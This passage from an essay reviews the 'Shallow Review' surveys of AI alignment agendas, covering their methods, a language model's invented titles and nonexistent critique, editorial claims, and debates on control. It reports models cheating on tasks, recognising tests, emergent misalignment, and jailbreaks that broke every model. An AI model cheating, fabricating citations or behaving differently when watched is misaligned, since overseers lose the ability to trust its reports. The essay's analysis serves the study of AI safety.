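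The team usually spent an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. Two hours is very little for the longer entries. The 2025 entry on red-teaming has 57 outputs, which leaves about two minutes for each. According to *Methodology*, a page on the 2025 review's website, the team also asked 10 friends in AI safety to review the draft and then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. The page doesn't give the number who replied.

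The 2025 spreadsheet lists agendas and papers separately, and the repository includes the candidate links as well as the finished data. Readers can therefore check whether the team missed a paper or saw it and left it out, which was impossible with the first edition.

### Invented titles

The 2025 edition also had a new kind of error. AE Studio, a design consultancy that does alignment research, has an entry for its "neglected approaches" agenda, a search for good ideas others have overlooked. Someone from the company commented that the three outputs listed had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a link that was plainly a placeholder. The commenter supplied the real outputs, blamed a language model for the errors and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

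Another reader asked how much of the post AI had written. Tomáš Gavenčiak replied for the team that people had written all of it, and pointed to the note on methods. According to that note, Arb Research used language models to crawl web pages, extract details such as titles, filter and sort the links, and do some of the final formatting. The team gave the models one simple task at a time and says it watched the results closely.

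Both accounts could be largely true. People could have written the prose while a model filled in titles, and a model asked for a title will sometimes make up a plausible one. The critique is harder to explain. According to the note, the team found critiques through citation searches, links between posts and searching by hand, none of which should produce an article that doesn't exist. The team acknowledges in the note that the models missed things, but doesn't mention that they might invent things.

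One bad entry out of about 70 doesn't discredit the edition, but it does show that the models' work was reviewed less closely than the note suggests, since one click would have exposed the placeholder. Invented titles are also harder to notice than the 2023 errors, because a title with a working link looks like a fact, while readers can see that a staff estimate is a guess.

### A short check

Someone who wants to rely on an entry can catch most of these errors fairly quickly:

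1. Note the edition and the copy, and look for the same agenda in the latest edition.
2. Open the outputs and critiques, and take titles and authors from the pages themselves.
3. Compare the theory of change with a statement by the researchers.
4. Trace any sum to the funder, and check whether it is a payment or a recommendation, what period it covers and whether it is for the whole organisation.
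5. Search the comments for the name of the agenda or its researchers.

Researchers could do much of this themselves if they could edit their entries. The reader who proposed a wiki in 2023 worried about strangers adding dubious projects, and suggested that researchers post descriptions of their work as comments for others to vote on. Another reader preferred a shared document, or one document per agenda, with a maintainer who would remind researchers to update their parts. The 2024 proposal for a public repository was similar but would also record every change.

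Any of these would have corrected the staff numbers sooner, and a record of changes would have shown what happened to Levoso's entry. But people who describe their own work have a reason to flatter it in the theories of change and critiques, though they don't always do so. FOCAL, a group that studies game theory for AI, submitted this critique of itself for the 2023 edition: "our theory of change is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

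## The reviews' opinions, and how they have held up

The "Shallow Review" surveys give opinions openly in their editorials, and less visibly in the wording of entries and the choice of critiques to list.

### Opinions inside the entries

Opinion shows most clearly in the wording of the "prosaic alignment" entry in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. The entry covers companies training models on their outputs, and Leech and Lynn supplied the assumptions behind it themselves. These include that things generally go smoothly, that no inner system with its own goals forms during training, that a model can't easily deceive people without practice, and that models learn roughly human concepts.

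They also wrote a theory of change, which they labelled a steelman (the best case they could make for a view they may not hold), and began the field for critiques with "hoo boy". According to the theory, people can notice and correct for some of the ways training pushes a model too far towards a flawed measure, which might reduce the risk a lot.

Listing assumptions like these is useful because a method can depend on something its users have never thought about. But these are the assumptions of someone who relies on this training alone. A company that uses it as one protection among several can believe that models deceive people quite easily and still think the training is worth doing. The list therefore makes the companies look more optimistic than their use of the method implies.

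The 2024 edition still labelled the theory "imputed", but in 2025 Arb Research printed nearly the same list in quotation marks without the label. A newcomer could easily mistake the reviewers' guess for a company's own statement.

The number of critiques listed for each agenda mostly reflects how much attention it gets. The 2023 entry on ambitious interpretability (the attempt to work out completely what a model computes) lists seven, while many small agendas have none. An agenda may have none simply because nobody has bothered to criticize it in public.

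The reviews mislabeled some sources as critiques. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of the Open Agency Architecture. A reader pointed out that the comment was a summary of the plan, and that Soares had said so in it. The 2024 edition used the same link, so the reader repeated the complaint a year later.

### Lynn's replies to critics

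Lynn's own judgments appear in a few replies in the comments on the 2024 review. LessWrong collects these replies in *All of Stag's Comments + Replies*.

One reader, eggsyntax, objected to the graveyard's entry for the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, saying that the team itself was gone. eggsyntax added that Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had said that OpenAI wasn't providing the computing power it had promised even before the team was dissolved. eggsyntax also hadn't seen any new work from OpenAI towards an automated alignment researcher, but admitted to knowing only what the press had reported.

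Lynn called this a fair observation, but thought OpenAI's Alignment Science group was continuing relevant work and invited evidence to the contrary. Their main claim was that the agenda was still active elsewhere in the field, even though its most prominent effort had ended. eggsyntax agreed that the agenda was "still very much alive" and dropped the objection.

The main claim has held up well. A year later, Arb Research's review listed a team for automated alignment research at Google DeepMind and one for "scalable alignment" under Leike at Anthropic. Lynn's claim about OpenAI looks weaker, because the same review reported an alignment team there but "no named successor to Superalignment" and no public alignment agenda. eggsyntax had conceded only the broader point, so the exchange never settled what was happening inside OpenAI.

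The other dispute was about a critique of guaranteed safe AI (systems with formal safety guarantees). The review cited Adam Gleave, a researcher at FAR, who doubted the ambitious versions were feasible and felt the team's more modest work avoided the hard parts of the problem. A reader called Satron wanted the citation removed because Gleave had given no reasons for either criticism.

Lynn kept it because it came from "someone contributing to the project", and added a footnote with Satron's complaint. Satron was happy with that. The decision seems right. Doubts from someone who supports a project are worth knowing about even without an argument, since that person has less reason than a rival to exaggerate them. But readers should also know that the doubts come without an argument, and the footnote makes that clear.

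### Four claims from 2023

The 2023 editorial is a short list of remarks, mostly in Leech's voice.

Leech thought, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". He granted that it was an excellent way into the field, with plenty of projects ready for newcomers. That is probably why he worried, since an area that is easy to enter attracts people whether or not it needs them most. The review estimated that about 80 people worked full-time on ambitious interpretability, and one or two on each of several theoretical agendas.

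A footnote to the same review quotes a contrary view from the writer Niplav, who compared interpretability to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. On this view, interpretability can absorb almost any number of people with only slowly diminishing returns, and anyone proposing another approach has to show that it is better.

By the end of 2025 there was evidence for both of them. The most popular method had been the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simple features for people to try to interpret. Arb Research lists an update in which Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results from the method on practical tasks and gave it lower priority. DeepMind researchers had also begun to argue for a "pragmatic" approach, which uses simpler tools on specific safety problems and gives up on explaining the model completely.

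In *AI in 2025* (2025), his separate editorial for the third edition, Leech said that public interpretability tools "sometimes work somewhat" for the first time. In one case, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being tested. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on artificial temptations then rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, which an ordinary test of its behaviour would have missed.

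Leech's doubt holds up better for the full reverse-engineering of models than for interpretability as a whole. It is hard to say more, because his claim was about what one more researcher would achieve there compared with elsewhere, and nobody has measured this. He also had a limited view of the area. The review at first said it was unclear whether anyone was still doing much manual reverse engineering. A reader who had worked with the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda replied that it made up about three quarters of their group's output, and the review was changed to say "alive and well".

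Leech said the big labs were "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, or supervising models with the help of other models, and that the bet depended on two assumptions.

One was that capabilities would not suddenly jump. Each generation of models can help people supervise the next only if the gap between them stays small enough for the weaker model to detect the stronger one's errors. The other was that no model would misgeneralise irreversibly. A model misgeneralises when it learns behaviour that fits its training but is wrong in other situations, and supervisors can fix this only if they find out in time and the model can still be corrected.

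The description of the labs was too strong. Leech's impression is understandable, because OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team, but OpenAI disbanded the team within about a year. By 2025 the labs' published safety work covered many methods, including filters around the model, monitoring of its written reasoning, and interpretability.

His account of what the bet depends on has held up better. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, can make it behave badly in general. This effect, called emergent misalignment, shows that a model can learn a much broader lesson than its trainers intended. In *AI in 2025* Leech counts it as good news on balance, because a model that links bad behaviours together might also link good ones. He gives one possible example, in which training a model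 to be honest about silly mistakes made it more honest about hidden objectives. This is thin evidence that models link good behaviours, compared with the series of experiments on bad ones.

The assumption about sudden jumps is harder to assess. Leech found that progress in 2025 was at least as fast as in earlier years of language models on three broad measures of ability, though he didn't fully trust the measures. Fast progress isn't necessarily a jump, since supervisors who use the newest models also improve. But fast progress leaves them less time to discover that a method has stopped working.

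**The field's real plan is to combine partial methods and hope they work.** Leech thought the field, which had no coordination or shared theory, would in practice "throw together a dozen things" that work on weaker systems. These included training on human feedback, restricting what a model can do, selecting its training data, scalable oversight and some automated alignment research. He added that a culture of safety would slow things down a little, and ended with "Who knows."

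This was the most accurate of the four claims. *AI in 2025* says that the world's actual strategy is still a stack of techniques "everyone admits are individually weak", and that Anthropic has acknowledged this as part of its plan. Leech is judging his own prediction, but the contents of the 2025 review support him. It has separate headings for filtering training data, for safeguards that run alongside a model and for monitoring its reasoning, and most of the industry funds training on outputs. The prediction is in some tension with the claim that the labs had staked everything on scalable oversight, which is only one technique in the stack.

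How well the strategy works depends on whether the methods fail independently. Suppose a harmful request has to get past four safeguards, each of which stops 80% of such requests. If the safeguards fail independently, 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 of the requests get through, or about one in 600, but if all four miss the same requests, one in five gets through.

Outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to the truth, because the companies don't publish their full stacks. Leech points out that people who attack the systems to test them don't learn which safeguard stopped them, and that most outside research tests one method at a time. EleutherAI, an open research group, had tried a few hundred combinations of methods. At the end of 2025, many general-purpose attacks still worked about 90% of the time and broke every model, which suggests that the companies' defences share weaknesses.

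**"Alignment" is becoming a fashionable and misused word.** The editorial noted that even Barack Obama was "sort of talking about it". Leech expected this to attract careerists, grifters, and people who misused the word because it was confusing and brought in money and goodwill. He said the field had already half-abandoned the term "AI safety" for similar reasons.

There was real confusion over the word. The 2024 editorial cites two researchers, Peli Grietzer and Tushant Jha, who wanted to retire it because it covered at least six different aims, from preventing an AI takeover to protecting people's ability to run their own lives. But the editorials give no examples of grifters, so that part of the claim is only an impression. In 2025 "safety" also had the opposite problem, that people wanted to avoid the word. By Leech's account, a push to make it low-status succeeded in Whitehall and Washington.

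### The 2024 and 2025 editorials

The 2024 editorial, by technicalities and four colleagues, is mostly about how fast AI was changing. They called 2024 a big year for capabilities, even though companies had not gained much from larger initial training runs. They warned that whatever safety properties language models had "are not set in stone". They thought two were at risk: training had involved little reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), and models' written reasoning was at least partly faithful to how they reached their answers.

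That warning seemed justified a year later. Companies relied much more on reinforcement learning in 2025, and Leech reports that some of the resulting models lied and cheated far more than earlier ones. OpenAI's o3 cheated to get a high score on more than 2% of hard but normal tasks and on 44% of impossible ones. In their written reasoning, some models had also begun to repeat the same word for no clear reason.

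The 2024 team was more hopeful about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe to release. They reasoned that if a convincing case is hard to make, its absence gives people an agreed reason to stop, and if real cases are easy to make, developers can make one for scalable oversight "and then win". This leaves out the most worrying possibility, that a case can be easy to make, convincing and wrong. A company under pressure to release a model has a strong incentive to produce such a case.

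The editorial also noted a continuing shift from alignment to control, meaning measures that stop an AI from doing harm even if it has bad goals. One reader thought this amounted to giving up. They argued that nobody can control a smarter being that wants to be free, that trying would be wrong, and that the approach didn't even work on their toddler. In their view, it seemed to work on AI only because models were not yet smarter than people.

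Another reader replied that control widens the safety margin. If a model is only just capable of dangerous scheming, control gives people a chance to catch it first. It also lets them get useful work out of somewhat stronger models, including work on alignment.

The reply is convincing about models near that threshold but barely addresses models far beyond it, which were the first reader's main concern. The two positions are compatible if people use control to gain time for alignment work. A reader of the 2025 review worried instead that control increases the danger by making early warning signs less likely. This would be a serious problem if safeguards stopped small incidents without anyone learning from them, but a monitor that catches a model misbehaving also provides warnings.

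Leech's main judgment on capabilities in the 2025 editorial was that AI had become much more impressive than the year before but "not proportionally more useful". This described AI in 2025, and such judgments go out of date faster than anything else in the reviews.

On safety, he found that models from the end of the year were better at following instructions, more likely to refuse malicious requests and less inclined to flatter than those from the start. They were also more autonomous and much better at recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being evaluated 58% of the time, compared with 22% for an earlier Claude model. He tentatively concluded that models misbehave less often but could do more damage when they do, and that people are less confident about all of this. He said he wished he could give a single number for the net change in safety, but couldn't.

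That opinion is more useful than most of the 2023 remarks because it comes with the measurements behind it, and a reader can disagree with a particular step. Leech also says he used to think that training a model's character was separate from aligning it and less important, but was no longer sure after the results on emergent misalignment.

### Funding and ties

In the 2023 review's conflict-of-interest statement, Leech says he "wrote the whole thing without funding". He often worked with the Alignment of Complex Systems group and with PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. He had also worked with the team behind shard theory, which studies how a model's values form in training. Lightspeed had given Arb an open-ended grant, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had once bought Leech a burrito. The review covers several of these groups.

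The statement is in the first person and covers only Leech. Taken literally, "wrote the whole thing" would mean that Lynn wrote none of the text, but the sentence is about money, so it is weak evidence about who wrote what. The review also suggests that readers who enjoyed it donate to Manifund, the LTFF, Lightspeed or MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The LTFF made Lynn's 2019 grant and published it at the time.

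Donors on Manifund paid for the 2024 edition, with a top-up from Open Philanthropy. According to Arb Research, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the 2025 edition. Coefficient Giving also funds some of the research listed in that edition, and the entries for that research name it as a funder.

### Reception

Habryka, who had assessed Lynn for the 2019 grant, chose the 2023 review for LessWrong's curated posts, which the site promotes to its readers. He thought such overviews were quite valuable and should come out every few months, and he found the opinions in this one "pretty good" overall. A reader later called the review solid and comprehensive, and returned to it as a reminder of what different organisations were working on.

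One commenter told the team not to do the 2024 review because its length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The team disagreed but put the objection at the top of their editorial, with a warning that "activity is not the same as progress". The warning is needed because an entry with twenty papers looks more successful than one with two, regardless of what the papers found.

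Other readers wanted more opinion. One commenter under the 2023 review called for an "extremely opinionated survey" that would look at the whole field from a single point of view and set out what each agenda has to assume. The commenter thought the field already had plenty of points of view but lacked agreement between them, and that people often couldn't tell whether they were disagreeing or just using different words. Such a survey would make it easier to translate between points of view and find the questions that have to be settled first. It would also be unfair to some agendas, and whoever wrote it would have to understand all of them deeply.

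A second commenter agreed and said they would have considered writing a review for their own reference if this one hadn't existed. The reply was that deep and shallow reviews serve different purposes, so having one kind shouldn't discourage people from writing the other.

The main obstacle is time. Another commenter had written about three opinionated assessments of other people's agendas, and each had taken something like 100 hours just to say clearly where they disagreed. At that rate, the roughly 50 entries in the 2023 edition would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and many of the agendas would have changed by the time the survey was finished. A survey of the five or six largest agendas would take a few months, making it a much more realistic project for a funder to support.
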